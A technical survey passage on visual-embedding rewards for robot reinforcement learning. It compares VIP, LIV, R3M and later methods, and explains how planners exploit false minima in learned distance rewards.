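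Playing a video backward is another way to detect a model that tracks elapsed time instead of task progress. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes a second correlation on the reversed video and combines it with the first in a harmonic mean. A model that scores 0.9 on the normal video and 0.3 on the reversed one gets 0.45. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also uses reversed playback, along with videos in which the robot returns to similar-looking states at different stages of a task.

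An embedding distance always passes the reversal test because the encoder processes each image separately. With a fixed goal image, a frame gets the same distance whether the video runs forward or backward. For the same reason, the distance can't distinguish two stages that look identical, and it can't depend directly on a frame's position in the video. It can still track elapsed time by responding only to the arm, which could give an excellent curve even if the drawer stayed shut until the end. Reversing the video wouldn't reveal this problem, but a video in which the arm makes the right movement and misses the handle would.

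Most published embedding-distance curves come from successful demonstrations, so they contain few near misses. Two encoders could have identical bump fractions, histograms and VOC scores on those videos and still differ in how close to the goal they place a near miss.

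## What happens when a planner or policy optimises the distance

A planner or a learning policy moves toward whatever states the reward favours, including near misses that recordings of successful attempts leave out. The main tests of this are in the VIP (2022) and LIV (2023) papers, which tested their own encoders.

### Planning toward a goal image

Ma and colleagues used the change in distance to a goal image as the MPPI planner's only reward. They tested it on 12 FrankaKitchen tasks, with three camera positions and three random seeds for each, giving 108 runs per encoder from easy starts and 108 from hard ones. They compared VIP with R3M, CLIP and two ImageNet encoders, one trained on labels and the other with MoCo. All five use a ResNet-50, so differences in their results come mainly from the training data and objectives.

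The set-up was favourable. The goal image was the last frame of a demonstration in the same simulated kitchen, and the easy runs began at the 20th frame of that demonstration. The planner tried candidate actions in the simulator itself, so it never mispredicted their effects, and any failure had to come from the reward or from too little search.

VIP solved about 30% of the tasks. It did much better than the other encoders from both kinds of start, and the others made at most trivial progress from hard starts. Ma and colleagues put more weight on the average than on any single task because the 20th-frame start, which they call crude, makes some tasks much easier and leaves others difficult. They don't report how the same planner does with FrankaKitchen's hand-written reward, so it's unclear how many of VIP's failures a better reward would have prevented.

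### When more search makes things worse

Ma and colleagues then let the planner try more candidate sequences at each step. VIP's average success rate rose steadily to 44%. Success often fell with R3M and the label-trained ResNet, the strongest of the other encoders. A planner with more candidates tends to find sequences with higher scores, so higher scores under these encoders often accompanied worse outcomes.

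Ordinary noise wouldn't cause this. It removes much of the benefit of searching more candidates, but the result still improves. Suppose each candidate's score is its real progress plus a random, normally distributed error, and the errors are typically twice as large as the real differences between candidates. The best-scoring of 32 candidates would then make about 0.9 standard deviations more real progress than the average candidate, and the best-scoring of 128 about 1.2.

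Success falls only if some bad states score better than almost any real progress and are rare enough for a small search to miss. Suppose one candidate sequence in 10,000 ends in such a false minimum. The table shows the chance that a planner finds at least one in a 50-step run, if candidates are independent.

| Candidates per step | Candidates per run | Chance of finding a false minimum |
|---|---|---|
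| 32 | 1,600 | 15% |
| 128 | 6,400 | 47% |
| 512 | 25,600 | 92% |

Once the robot is there, every way out increases the distance, so it stays. MPPI's candidates aren't independent, and MPPI moves toward a weighted average of the good ones, so the real chances would differ. But a stronger search makes the same flaw in the reward more harmful.

VIP's training videos don't explain its advantage. Ma and colleagues repeated the test with two more encoders trained on Ego4D, a MoCo encoder and a masked autoencoder (which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image), and both did poorly. The masked autoencoder improved with more search, as VIP did, but its success rate stayed far lower. Improvement with search therefore isn't enough to show that a reward is good.

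After each step, Ma and colleagues also measured how far the robot and the object were from their positions in the goal image. With VIP, both errors fell fairly reliably across tasks and camera views. With several other encoders, the robot's error rose on average. This is surprising, because moving the arm into its final pose is usually the easiest way to make an image look like the goal. The planner had evidently found images that those encoders placed closer to the goal even though the arm was farther from its goal position.

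### Agreement with the hand-written reward

Ma and colleagues checked the embedding rewards from VIP and R3M more directly by comparing them with the hand-written reward for the same task at every step of the planner's runs from easy starts. On 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward correlated strongly with the hand-written one for at least one of the three cameras. The highest R² was 0.95, meaning that a linear fit accounted for 95% of the variation. R3M's reward correlated much more weakly. Both encoders' rewards had misleading local minima, and R3M's were more severe.

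These correlations probably make VIP look better than it is. They come from the best of three camera views, which someone with one fixed camera may not have. The hand-written reward also includes the error in the robot's pose, so an encoder that tracked only the arm would still agree with it to some extent. Each encoder was also judged on the runs that its own reward had produced. VIP's agreement was strongest on runs that completed the task, so part of its lead over R3M comes from having more of those runs.

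### Learning by trial and error

Ma and colleagues thought a policy trained by trial and error might escape minima that trap a 12-step planner, because the policy explores over many attempts. They trained policies in the same kitchen for 500,000 steps from easy starts and a million from hard ones, using natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm. The frozen encoder supplied both the reward and the policy's description of the scene.

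VIP reached 40% success overall, again well ahead of the other encoders. Its dense reward was essential. In a control experiment, the policy solved nothing when it kept VIP's embeddings but received a reward only on success. Replacing the embeddings with the exact positions of the robot and objects didn't help. Without a dense reward, the robot evidently found too few successes to learn from.

The 40% can't be compared directly with the planner's 30%, because Ma and colleagues tested each policy every 10,000 training steps and reported the highest success rate so far. Each policy's figure is therefore the best of 50 or 100 tests.

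### Weighting demonstrations on a real robot

The real-robot study in the VIP paper used the distance in a more limited way. A Franka arm learned four tasks from recordings, without practising. In ordinary behaviour cloning, every recorded action counts equally. In reward-weighted regression, an action counts more if the distance to the goal fell when the demonstrator took it:

L = −E[ e^(τR) log π(a | φ(o)) ]

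Here R is the step-change reward, π(a | φ(o)) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action a, and τ sets how strongly the reward affects the weights. If every action has the same reward, this reduces to behaviour cloning.

Three of the tasks had 20 successful demonstrations each. The drawer-closing task had 10 successful demonstrations and 20 failed ones, which Ma and colleagues added to make the easiest task harder. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

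| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, copying only | R3M, weighted | R3M, copying only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Place melon | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

With ten trials, only large differences are informative. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, and seven in ten with a rate from 35% to 93%, so the bottle task doesn't show which encoder is better. The differences on the towel and melon tasks are large enough to show this. If both encoders were equally good at placing the melon, a split of six successes to none would happen only about once in a hundred experiments.

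The gain over copying measures the reward better than the success rate does, because the success rate also depends on the quality of each encoder's features. VIP's reward added 40 to 70 percentage points on every task. R3M's added 70 points on the drawer task, where it had failures to filter out, and nothing on the last two. VIP's policies also sometimes tried again after failing to close the drawer or catch the edge of the towel, and even in failed melon trials the gripper grasped the melon.

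Pre-training was essential for VIP. When Ma and colleagues trained it from scratch on only the recordings for each task, the robot never succeeded, and a hardware safety check almost always stopped it.

This is a much milder test of the distance than planning, because the policy only uses the reward to choose among recorded actions. A false minimum in the distance can do harm only if a recording passes through it, and three of the four tasks had no failed recordings. The policy also never searches for higher reward, so it can't exploit the encoder's mistakes.

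The comparison also depends on the scale of the embeddings, which neither the VIP loss nor the R3M loss fixes. At τ = 0.1, the setting for every task except the drawer, an action gets twice the weight of another only if its step reduces the distance by 6.9 units more. The same τ can therefore give actions very different weights with one encoder and almost equal weights with the other. R3M's failure to improve on the melon and towel tasks could be partly due to rewards too small to change the weights much.

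### Planning from a sentence

The LIV paper tested a planner with sentences as goals, using six MetaWorld instructions, such as "close drawer", and five FrankaKitchen tasks. In MetaWorld, the planner tried 200 sequences of 20 actions and used a learned video model to predict their results. In FrankaKitchen, it tried 128 sequences of 50 actions in the simulator, starting the search from a fixed motion that brings the gripper near the right object but doesn't perform the task.

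LIV's planning horizons are as long as the recorded episodes, so a candidate sequence can run to the end of the task. Because LIV rewards the change at each step, the intermediate terms cancel in the sum, and the planner only needs a correct ranking of final images. VIP's planner had a 12-step horizon, so it also needed the distance to fall along the path.

The table includes LOREL, an earlier method that trains a classifier to judge whether the change since the first image completes the instruction. R3M's reward is the score from its language head. The fine-tuned models were trained on recordings from the test environment.

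| Reward | FrankaKitchen | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| LIV | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| R3M | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| R3M, fine-tuned | 16.1% | 43.9% |
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with its own loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| LOREL | 9.6% | 47.9% |
| LOREL, started from R3M | 16.8% | 47.5% |

Before fine-tuning, R3M has a higher success rate than LIV in FrankaKitchen, but the paper marks its 8.8% with an asterisk. R3M's success rose to 12.1% when Ma and colleagues replaced the instructions with random ones, so the score doesn't measure how well it performs the named task. They explain that R3M's head learned to give higher scores to frames farther apart in time, which usually look more different, so it favours any action that visibly changes the scene. This bias is useful here because the starting motion puts the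 gripper beside the right object, and moving that object is often most of the task.

Random instructions also barely changed the success rate of LIV without fine-tuning, which fell from 1.3% to 1.0%, but that rate was already close to zero. The fine-tuned versions of LIV and R3M both dropped to zero, as they should if they follow the instruction. In DecisionNCE's later FrankaKitchen test, LIV was slightly ahead of R3M's head, but both succeeded too rarely for either released model to be a usable language reward in that simulator.

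Fine-tuned LIV had the highest average in both environments. Its lead in FrankaKitchen was small, with three other rewards within five points of it and margins of error of about four points. In MetaWorld, it led LOREL by 7.3 points when the planner refined its candidates once. Refining them three times raised LIV to 57.8% and LOREL to 55.4%, which reduced the lead to 2.4 points.

The extra refinement gives only weak evidence that a planner exploits these language rewards. CLIP fell from 18.2% to 14.7%, which is within its margin of error, though Ma and colleagues suggest that the stronger search exploited its reward. R3M hardly changed, at 18.1%, and LIV without fine-tuning rose to 34%.

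CLIP's own loss had made its features worse for imitation, but it made CLIP a better reward in both environments. Ma and colleagues point out that this loss aligns the last frame with the sentence, and that the planner scores only the last image.

### Adding LIV to a success reward

Other groups later put these rewards to a harder test. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained policies on ten MetaWorld tasks for a million steps. The policies received exact positions, so LIV affected them only through the reward. The reward at each step was 0.05 times the cosine similarity between the robot's camera image and the instruction, plus 1 when the robot completed the task.

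| Task | Success reward alone | With LIV added |
|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Open window | 80% | 40% |
| Close window | 60% | 60% |
| Reach a position | 60% | 80% |
| Open door | 50% | 0% |
| Open drawer | 20% | 0% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 37% | 28% |

The remaining four tasks scored zero in both columns. LIV helped with reaching, which only requires the arm to be in the right place, and hurt performance on three tasks that require moving an object. CLIP's similarity gave an average of 38%, so LIV's training on kitchen videos brought no benefit here. Similarity alone, without the success reward, solved none of the ten tasks. With only five training runs per task, the nine-point drop in the average is less informative than the robot's behaviour.

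On the door task, the gripper moved to where it would be after opening the door but never touched the handle. HOLD's pushing policy had reached the same kind of false minimum. On the window-closing task, a policy trained on the similarity reward stopped close to the window, also without touching the handle.

The form of the reward probably contributed. Fu and colleagues added the raw similarity instead of its change from step to step, so the guarantee for reward shaping doesn't apply, and the extra reward can change which policy is best. A robot that waits where the cosine is 0.1 higher earns an extra 0.005 per step, which adds up to the reward for one success after 200 steps. Fu and colleagues found that larger weights on the similarity usually gave worse results, which fits this explanation.

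Two changes improved the results. One was to add a second policy, trained only on the success reward, that took turns controlling the robot and could move the arm out of a false minimum. This change alone raised the average with LIV's reward to 54%. The other was to train two small networks on top of LIV's frozen encoders. Until the robot first succeeded, these networks learned to rank images by their embedding distance to a goal image. After that, they learned to score images from successful attempts above images from failed ones, and later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones.

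Together, the two changes raised the average to 76%, or 70% without the goal image. The distance to a goal image therefore helped somewhat in finding the first success, even though similarity to the sentence had been misleading. But a version without LIV's pretrained embeddings also beat the success reward alone, so not all of the improvement came from LIV.

### Recordings with near misses

Most of the evidence that VIP works better than R3M as a reward comes from the VIP paper. In the four-part kitchen task from the previous section, the two did equally well. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared both with a new reward on a real UR5 arm, using recordings that included many near misses.

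A comparison of PROGRESSOR, VIP and R3M as rewards used recordings of 20 successes and 20 failures for each of four robot tasks. In the failures, the gripper missed the drawer or the cup by a few centimetres, or the robot stopped pushing a block halfway to its target. Policies were trained on these recordings by reward-weighted regression, and each was tested 20 times. With VIP or R3M as the reward, the policies had moderate success at closing a drawer but did much worse at pushing the block and placing the cup. PROGRESSOR did best on all four tasks, and its average rewards separated the successful recordings from the failed ones more clearly.

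PROGRESSOR's network takes the first image, the current image and the goal image, and estimates how much of the task is done. If the first image is frame 10 and the goal is frame 60, the correct answer for frame 30 is 0.4. The network also estimates its uncertainty, and higher uncertainty lowers the reward. Like LIV, it had been trained on EPIC-KITCHENS, without any robot data.

The weights may have favoured PROGRESSOR, however. Ayalew and colleagues computed the VIP and R3M rewards from pairs of successive frames, in 400-step recordings at 30 frames per second. If an encoder's distance falls by 10 units over a recording, the average step has a reward of 0.025. With τ = 0.1, that changes an action's weight by only 0.25%, so the training is almost plain behaviour cloning. PROGRESSOR's reward uses the estimated progress itself, not its change from one frame to the next. An increase in estimated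 progress from 0 to 1 raises the weight by 11%, before the uncertainty term. A fairer comparison would tune τ for each reward. The experiment does show that VIP and R3M can't simply replace one another in an existing training set-up, even when the robot only learns from recordings.

### Correcting the reward as the robot learns

Ayalew and colleagues also tested time contrast in MetaWorld, where the reward had to guide a policy learning from scratch. They trained a time-contrastive encoder on 100 successful runs of each of six tasks in the same simulator, but it failed on all six. The encoder had already seen the robot, the objects and the camera view, so the gap between human videos and robots can't be the reason. Ayalew and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between expert runs and the states that an untrained policy reaches.

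The remedy, called push-back, is to keep lowering the reward model's estimates for images from the robot's own attempts while the policy learns. If the model estimates that an image is 60% of the way to the goal, training moves that estimate toward 54%. The model also continues to train on expert runs, so that its estimates for those stay high. The reward for a false minimum therefore falls gradually as the robot keeps visiting it.

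Push-back helped most at opening a door and hammering, though even without it PROGRESSOR beat the other methods at opening a drawer and reaching. Push-back becomes a problem once the robot starts to succeed, because the program doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones and lowers the estimates for both. On the reaching task, the robot did very well after a tenth of the training and then got worse. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back had begun to penalise successful behaviour.

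*ProgAgent* (2026) adopts a similar correction. It describes false positives as a common weakness of rewards learned without labels, especially in unexplored states that look familiar. Zhang and colleagues instead train the ReWiND reward model in advance, rewinding successful recordings to imitate failures. They report that policies using ReWiND adapted to new tasks twice as well as their baselines in simulation, and that ReWiND improved pre-trained policies fivefold on a real two-armed robot.

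Newer rewards that don't use embedding distance can have false maxima too. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2026) trained policies to close a drawer and a microwave in LIBERO, another manipulation simulator. One reward came from Robo-Dopamine, a large model that estimates progress on a task. Over five training runs per task, policies trained with it often earned more reward without getting closer to finishing, and they learned neither task. On the microwave task, the 20% of test points with the highest Robo-Dopamine reward had a success rate of 0.5%.

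Dream2Reward nearly always succeeded on both tasks by the end of training. It uses embeddings from a frozen general-purpose encoder but doesn't measure distance to a goal. A second network uses recent frames and the instruction to predict how the embedding would change over the next half second of a successful run. The reward is high when the actual change is similar in direction and size to the predicted one. If the gripper stops in the right pose beside the handle, the reward is low because the embedding has stopped changing while the network still predicts a change.

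## Encoders with useful features but no ready reward

VIP might give a better reward than R3M simply because it represents scenes better. Ma and colleagues checked this by using the encoders for behaviour cloning, which does not use distance to the goal. They followed the R3M paper's protocol, with three camera views for each of its 12 tasks. The table shows the average of each policy's best success rate during training.

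| Encoder | Pre-training images | Success |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | Ego4D | 55.9% |
| VIP | Ego4D | 53.6% |
| Least-squares variant of VIP | Ego4D | 51.5% |
| R3M without language | Ego4D | 51.2% |
| MoCo | ImageNet | 45.0% |
| CLIP | Internet images with captions | 44.3% |
| ResNet50 trained on labels | ImageNet | 41.8% |

A planner makes little progress when its reward is distance in R3M's embedding space. But R3M's features are at least as useful to a policy as VIP's, so feature quality can't explain why VIP gives the better reward.

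All four encoders trained on Ego4D beat the other three. Ma and colleagues suspect that the footage is largely responsible, but only those four also learned from the order of video frames. In the R3M paper, a MoCo encoder trained on Ego4D trailed R3M by about 10 points, and in these results the MoCo encoder trained on ImageNet trails R3M by 11. Learning from frame order may therefore matter more than the footage.

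### Why a policy can use features that spoil a distance

Suppose an embedding has two entries. The first records the daylight on a kitchen counter and changes by several units as clouds pass. The second records the angle of a stove knob, from 0 (off) to 1 (on). The task is to turn the knob on, and the goal image has the embedding (6, 1).

| Knob | Daylight entry | Knob entry | Distance to goal | Cosine with goal | Policy's turning speed |
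|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.986 | 5 |
| Halfway | 4 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.999 | 2.5 |
| On | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.988 | 0 |

The embedding distance to the goal grows as the robot turns the knob, because the daylight happens to fade at the same time. Cosine similarity also fails as a reward, since it ranks the half-turned knob first. A policy can still use the same two numbers. The policy in the table multiplies the remaining turn by 5 and gives the daylight no weight.

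Behaviour cloning learns such weights from the demonstrations. People turned the knob the same way in any light, so any weight on daylight makes the copied actions worse, and training reduces that weight. Nothing corrects a frozen encoder's distance in this way, as the drawer example for R3M showed.

Dividing each entry by its usual spread would fix this small example. With spreads of 3 for daylight and 0.4 for the knob, the distances become 2.5, 1.42 and 1. But R3M's embedding has 2,048 entries, and most of them may be irrelevant to a given task. If a hundred irrelevant entries each differ from the goal by half their usual spread, they add 25 to the squared distance, while a full turn of the knob changes it by only 6.25. The right weights also depend on the task, since a robot that had to open the curtains would need the daylight entry.

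### Fourteen encoders and three ways to train a policy

In *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control*, Hu and colleagues compared 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated tasks in MetaWorld, FrankaKitchen and Robosuite, another manipulation simulator. They trained policies by behaviour cloning, by reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards, and by reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the embeddings. The policies received only the camera image, without the arm-position readings that the R3M protocol supplies.

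The results with hand-written rewards are too noisy to rank the encoders, even though CLIP did very well on MetaWorld and came last on Robosuite. When Hu and colleagues repeated the MetaWorld experiment with six new random seeds, R3M's success rate changed by about 25 percentage points. They found that reliably comparing R3M with just one other encoder took 40 or more runs.

Behaviour cloning and the embedding reward gave much steadier results, and they ranked the encoders differently. R3M was the best of the 14 at behaviour cloning, but with its embeddings as the reward, policies succeeded only 25% of the time, the second-worst result. The masked autoencoder was close to zero in all three simulators. But VICRegL, which trained only on ImageNet photographs, came close behind R3M at cloning and was also among the strong encoders for the reward.

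Hu and colleagues did not use the distance to one goal image. Their reward comes from a method called ROT, which compares the robot's whole run with one expert demonstration by optimal transport. The cost of matching robot frame t to expert frame t′ is

C(t, t′) = 1 − cos(φ(o_t), φ(e_t′))

The program then looks for the cheapest way to match the two runs, written μ(t, t′), in which every frame of either run carries the same total weight. The reward for robot frame t is

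r(o_t) = −Σ C(t, t′) μ(t, t′), summed over the expert frames t′

In a three-frame demonstration, the first frame might have an embedding distance of 0.2 from the second and 0.4 from the third. A robot that stays at the first frame for three steps can match only a third of its run to that frame. It has to match the rest to the second and third frames, so its total reward is −(0 + 0.2 + 0.4)/3 = −0.2. A robot that visits all three frames gets 0, even if it visits them in reverse order, because the matching ignores time.

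This reward therefore requires the encoder to give corresponding stages of two runs similar embeddings, as did the time-contrastive reward that tracked a demonstration. The distance to the last frame can rise and fall any number of times, so such fluctuations alone can't explain R3M's poor result. The result is more informative because ROT also uses behaviour cloning, where R3M should have had an advantage. The policy first learns to copy the demonstration, and a cloning loss stays in its training afterwards.

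### What predicted a good reward

The strongest rewards came from encoders such as MoCo v2, VICRegL and DINO, which are trained to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same photograph. This training acts directly on the similarity between whole-image embeddings, which the reward uses. PixPro and DenseCL, which concentrate on local patches, did less well.

The masked autoencoder's loss doesn't directly train the similarity between two embeddings. Hu and colleagues suspect that the embeddings all lie in a narrow cone, which would give any two images a high cosine similarity. For example, if every embedding shares a component of length 10 and each image adds a component of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, two different images have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A policy network can subtract the shared component, but cosine similarity includes it. When Hu and colleagues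 compared frames from two expert runs of the same door-opening task, MoCo v2's embeddings matched corresponding stages, while the masked autoencoder's embeddings made almost every frame of one run equally similar to every frame of the other.

They also looked for quick measurements that predict success. For behaviour cloning, they trained a single linear layer to predict 57 numbers from the embedding, including joint positions, object locations and the distances between gripper and objects. The layer's error had a correlation of −0.78 with cloning success in FrankaKitchen, so encoders with lower errors tended to give better policies. For the embedding reward, the best predictor was k-nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, which had a correlation of 0.91 with success. The k-nearest-neighbour method labels a photograph using the labelled photographs closest to it in the embedding.

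These two predictors differ in the same way as the policy and the distance in the knob example, because the linear layer learns its own weights while nearest-neighbour search uses the distances as they are. However, the 0.91 correlation covers only the encoders trained on ImageNet, which excludes R3M and VIP, and the masked autoencoder scores so low on both measures (27.4% accuracy and almost no success) that it may account for much of the correlation. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on photographs also doesn't measure whether an encoder can distinguish a gripper that has grasped a handle from one that has missed it.

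MoCo succeeds here, but in the VIP paper the distance between its embeddings was a poor guide for planning. Both results can be right, because an encoder may be able to match the stages of two similar runs without giving a distance that a planner can follow from the first stage to the last.

### Learning the weights from labelled states

Value-based pre-training is one way to get a useful distance. Several methods from 2026 obtain a reward without it, usually by using extra information about the task.

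The most direct approach is to train a small reward network on the frozen features, so that it learns how to weight them, as a policy does. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, did this with DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder. In Liu and Ding's placement tests, the plain distance between features from this encoder family barely tracked the object, but those features may still contain information about it that a trained network could use.

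The network takes two camera images, one from a camera on the gripper. DINOv3 divides each image into 1,024 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The first layer reduces each patch to four numbers, and later layers reduce these to a single score. A frozen language model embeds the instruction, and another small network turns this embedding into a factor and an offset for each feature in the scoring layers. The instruction can therefore change how much each feature counts. In the knob example, it could set the factor for daylight to zero.

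The labels come from simulators' hand-written rewards on 24 tasks, mostly from MetaWorld. The program draws two states of the same task and trains the network to score the one with the higher reward above the other. If the two scores differ by Δs, with a positive sign when the order is right, the loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−Δs/2))

The loss is 0.31 for a difference of 2 in the right direction and 1.31 for the same difference in the wrong direction. The 770 recorded runs include expert and random behaviour. When an expert completes its task, random actions replace it until the task is undone, and then the expert takes over again, so the network learns from many failed and half-undone states.

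On new runs of the training tasks, the network ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was lower for larger differences, where many pairs show almost the same picture just before and just after the robot loses its grip. Krack and colleagues note that the network can't identify the exact frame in which an object slips.

The harder test was closing a drawer, after training that included opening one. Accuracy fell from 93% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. Part of the drop comes from MetaWorld's own reward for this task, which is mostly either zero or full, so random runs have little ordering for the method to recover. On expert runs, the rank correlation was still 0.72, down from 0.94. For now, the method mainly converts a reward already written for a simulator into one that works from camera images. That is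 useful for transfer to a real robot, but the only real-robot evidence is a plot of the reward during expert runs of one cube-picking task.

Krack and colleagues also trained policies on eight of the training tasks, adding the score to a success reward as potential-based shaping. The policies received exact object positions, so the images affected only the reward. The robot learned some tasks, such as closing a window, from the success reward alone. It learned most others only with the shaped reward or the hand-written one, and it never learned the assembly task. The paper shows these results as learning curves, without an average gain, and has no comparison with the plain DINOv3 distance.

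### Keeping the direction of the task

A method can also choose weights without labelled states, given a rough direction in which the embedding should move. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets this direction from pictures of the start and the goal. It keeps the part of an embedding's change along the line between their embeddings and shrinks the rest to a fifth of its size.

This works well in the knob example if both pictures have the same light. The direction from the start, (6, 0), to the goal, (6, 1), then involves only the knob. After the shrinking, the three states are at distances 1, 0.64 and 0.6 from the goal, which is the right order. But if the daylight entry was 3 in the start picture, the direction from (3, 0) to (6, 1) is mostly daylight. An untouched knob in bright light then counts as 90% of the way to the goal, and a fully turned knob in dim light as 10%.

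Zhou and colleagues prove that the shrinking raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 25, measured in squared lengths, but they count everything along the line as signal. For their result on steadily rising rewards, they also assume that movement along the line increases with progress on average, which doesn't hold with the second start picture. In manipulation, the arm usually moves between the two pictures as well, so its pose becomes part of the direction.

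To make the assumption more plausible, they divide each task into stages, each with its own phrase and goal picture. They also fine-tune CLIP first instead of using it frozen. In their MetaWorld images, CLIP's embeddings clustered by camera position instead of by task, so viewpoint is a real example of a large irrelevant feature. The fine-tuning takes about two hours on 500 simulator images of scenes from several cameras, and trains one encoder for the scene and another for the viewpoint. A decoder has to rebuild a target image from the scene embedding of the same moment seen from another camera and the viewpoint embedding of a different scene seen from the same camera as the target image. This pushes camera information out of the scene embedding. When the researchers changed the camera every five steps of an expert run, the original CLIP reward swung widely, while the fine-tuned one stayed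 consistent.

The final reward is the cosine similarity between the filtered image embedding and a similarly filtered phrase embedding. A threshold removes low scores, which a robot could otherwise collect without making progress. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the 97th percentile of scores from the first 10,000 steps, then added the thresholded score, with a weight of 0.05, to a reward of 1 for success.

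On eight MetaWorld tasks, policies learned faster and succeeded more often with this reward than with LIV's similarity or with FuRL. They did as well as policies trained with MetaWorld's hand-written reward on pressing a button and closing a window, and better on pushing and opening a door. These results, too, appear only as learning curves averaged over five runs. Removing either the direction filter or the stages slowed learning without lowering the final success rate, so the direction alone doesn't explain the gain. The stages need extra pictures, but a language model and an image generator can supply them. On the button task, policies trained with generated pictures learned at least as well as those trained with simulator frames.

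### Scoring the change since the start

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, need only a sentence that describes the finished state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". They leave CLIP frozen and add a term for the first image of the episode, o₀:

Φ(o) = 0.7 cos(φ(o), ψ(l)) − 0.3 cos(φ(o), φ(o₀))

The score rises as the image becomes more like the sentence and less like the start. The second term rewards any visible change, whether or not it helps, much as R3M's language head did.

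Zhang and colleagues also tried captioning each image with a vision-language model and comparing the caption with the goal sentence. They tested both versions on 24 frames from six successful episodes, which gives 18 steps from one stage of a task to a later one. The direct version rewarded 13 of the 18 steps and the best caption version rewarded 12. This difference is too small to show which method is better, and random guessing would get at least 13 steps right about once in 20 tries. The direct version's reward rose throughout the episode in only two of the six. Captions often described progress that had not happened, such as a peg "partially inserted" while it lay on the table. Captioning also took about two seconds per image, compared with five milliseconds for CLIP alone, so Zhang and colleagues adopted the direct version.

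Small objects were a problem for CLIP too. The peg was about 7 pixels long in the input image, which this version of CLIP processes in patches 32 pixels wide.

The full reward also includes a completion bonus that switches on gradually around Φ = 0.7. With the formula above, Φ can reach 0.7 only if the image matches the sentence perfectly and has no positive similarity to the first image, so at the printed default the bonus must be almost inactive. Zhang and colleagues report faster learning and higher success when they add their reward to a hand-written one, but the task they name in these results is a four-legged robot walking to a target, so the gain for manipulation is still unknown.

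### Taking the arm out of the scene

The robot's arm is an irrelevant feature that causes several of the false minima in earlier sections. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) removes the arm before computing any distance. It replaces the image encoder with an object detector and a graph network. Each detected object becomes a node with a class and a bounding box, and the links between nodes hold the distances between boxes. The network turns this graph into an embedding, giving no weight to the robot's node and extra weight to objects that have moved.

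Protopapa and colleagues train the network separately for each task, on demonstration videos without recorded actions. One loss is the cycle-consistency loss that Zakka and colleagues used for their block-sweeping reward. Another trains a decoder to recover the objects and their bounding boxes from the embedding, so that the embedding retains this information. The reward is again the negative straight-line distance from the current embedding to the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames, plus a bonus when a small classifier predicts that the task is complete.

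This design rules out the false minimum in which the arm reaches its final pose beside an untouched object. However, the distance can't fall while the gripper approaches an object, because nothing in the graph has changed yet, so the robot has to find its first contact without guidance. Bounding boxes also leave out much of what cameras show, and would barely reflect the angle of a round knob or the level of liquid in a cup. The classifier learns from successful demonstrations, with their earlier frames as the negative examples, so its training data contains no near misses.

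For long tasks, Protopapa and colleagues split the task where the reward changes suddenly along the demonstrations, then train a separate reward and policy for each part. Universal Visual Decomposer similarly used breaks in a distance curve, but with general-purpose encoders. Across four long tasks, Protopapa and colleagues' policies completed the whole task 74.4% of the time, 35.3 points more than the best learned or language-guided alternative and 25.4 points more than a carefully engineered manual reward. This is the clearest numerical gain among these methods, but it reflects the combined effect of the graph, the masking of the arm and the division into parts, so it doesn't show how much the distance itself improved.

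### Using the distance only at the end

Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose the smallest addition, which is to judge a robot's attempts using the visual encoder already in its control model, without further training. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which contain such an encoder and turn camera images and instructions directly into movements.

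The program stores the embeddings of the final images of successful demonstrations. After an attempt, it embeds the robot's final image, finds the nearest stored embeddings and averages their squared distances from it to get d. The reward is e^(−d/τ), where τ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Storing many final embeddings allows for several acceptable positions of an object, whereas VIP's real-robot experiments averaged them into one. To avoid rewarding an attempt because one image happens to look successful, the program can use the lowest reward over a short period after the attempt. The only supervision comes from the demonstrations already recorded to train the policy, although a few labelled failures could help to set a threshold for success.

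Schaffer and colleagues give a reward only at the end, because similarity to a final state usually doesn't rise steadily during a valid attempt. Bumps and flat stretches in the distance curve therefore do no harm, but the distance must still separate near misses clearly from successes, using features that weren't trained for this purpose. Their laboratory robot puts a small green cube into a container. Its encoder combines DINOv2 with SigLIP, and the simplest version summarises the whole image in one vector, on which a small cube may have little effect. They plan to test the score on near misses, such as a cube beside the container or still held above it.

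The paper reports no improvement from the reward yet. The existing policy, trained by imitation on 245 demonstrations, succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts. The most common identified error, in 8 of the 22 failures, was failing to centre the gripper over the cube. Schaffer and colleagues intend to leave this policy as it is and train a second one by trial and error to make small corrections to its movements. The corrected robot would need about 38 successes in another 50 attempts to show a clear improvement.
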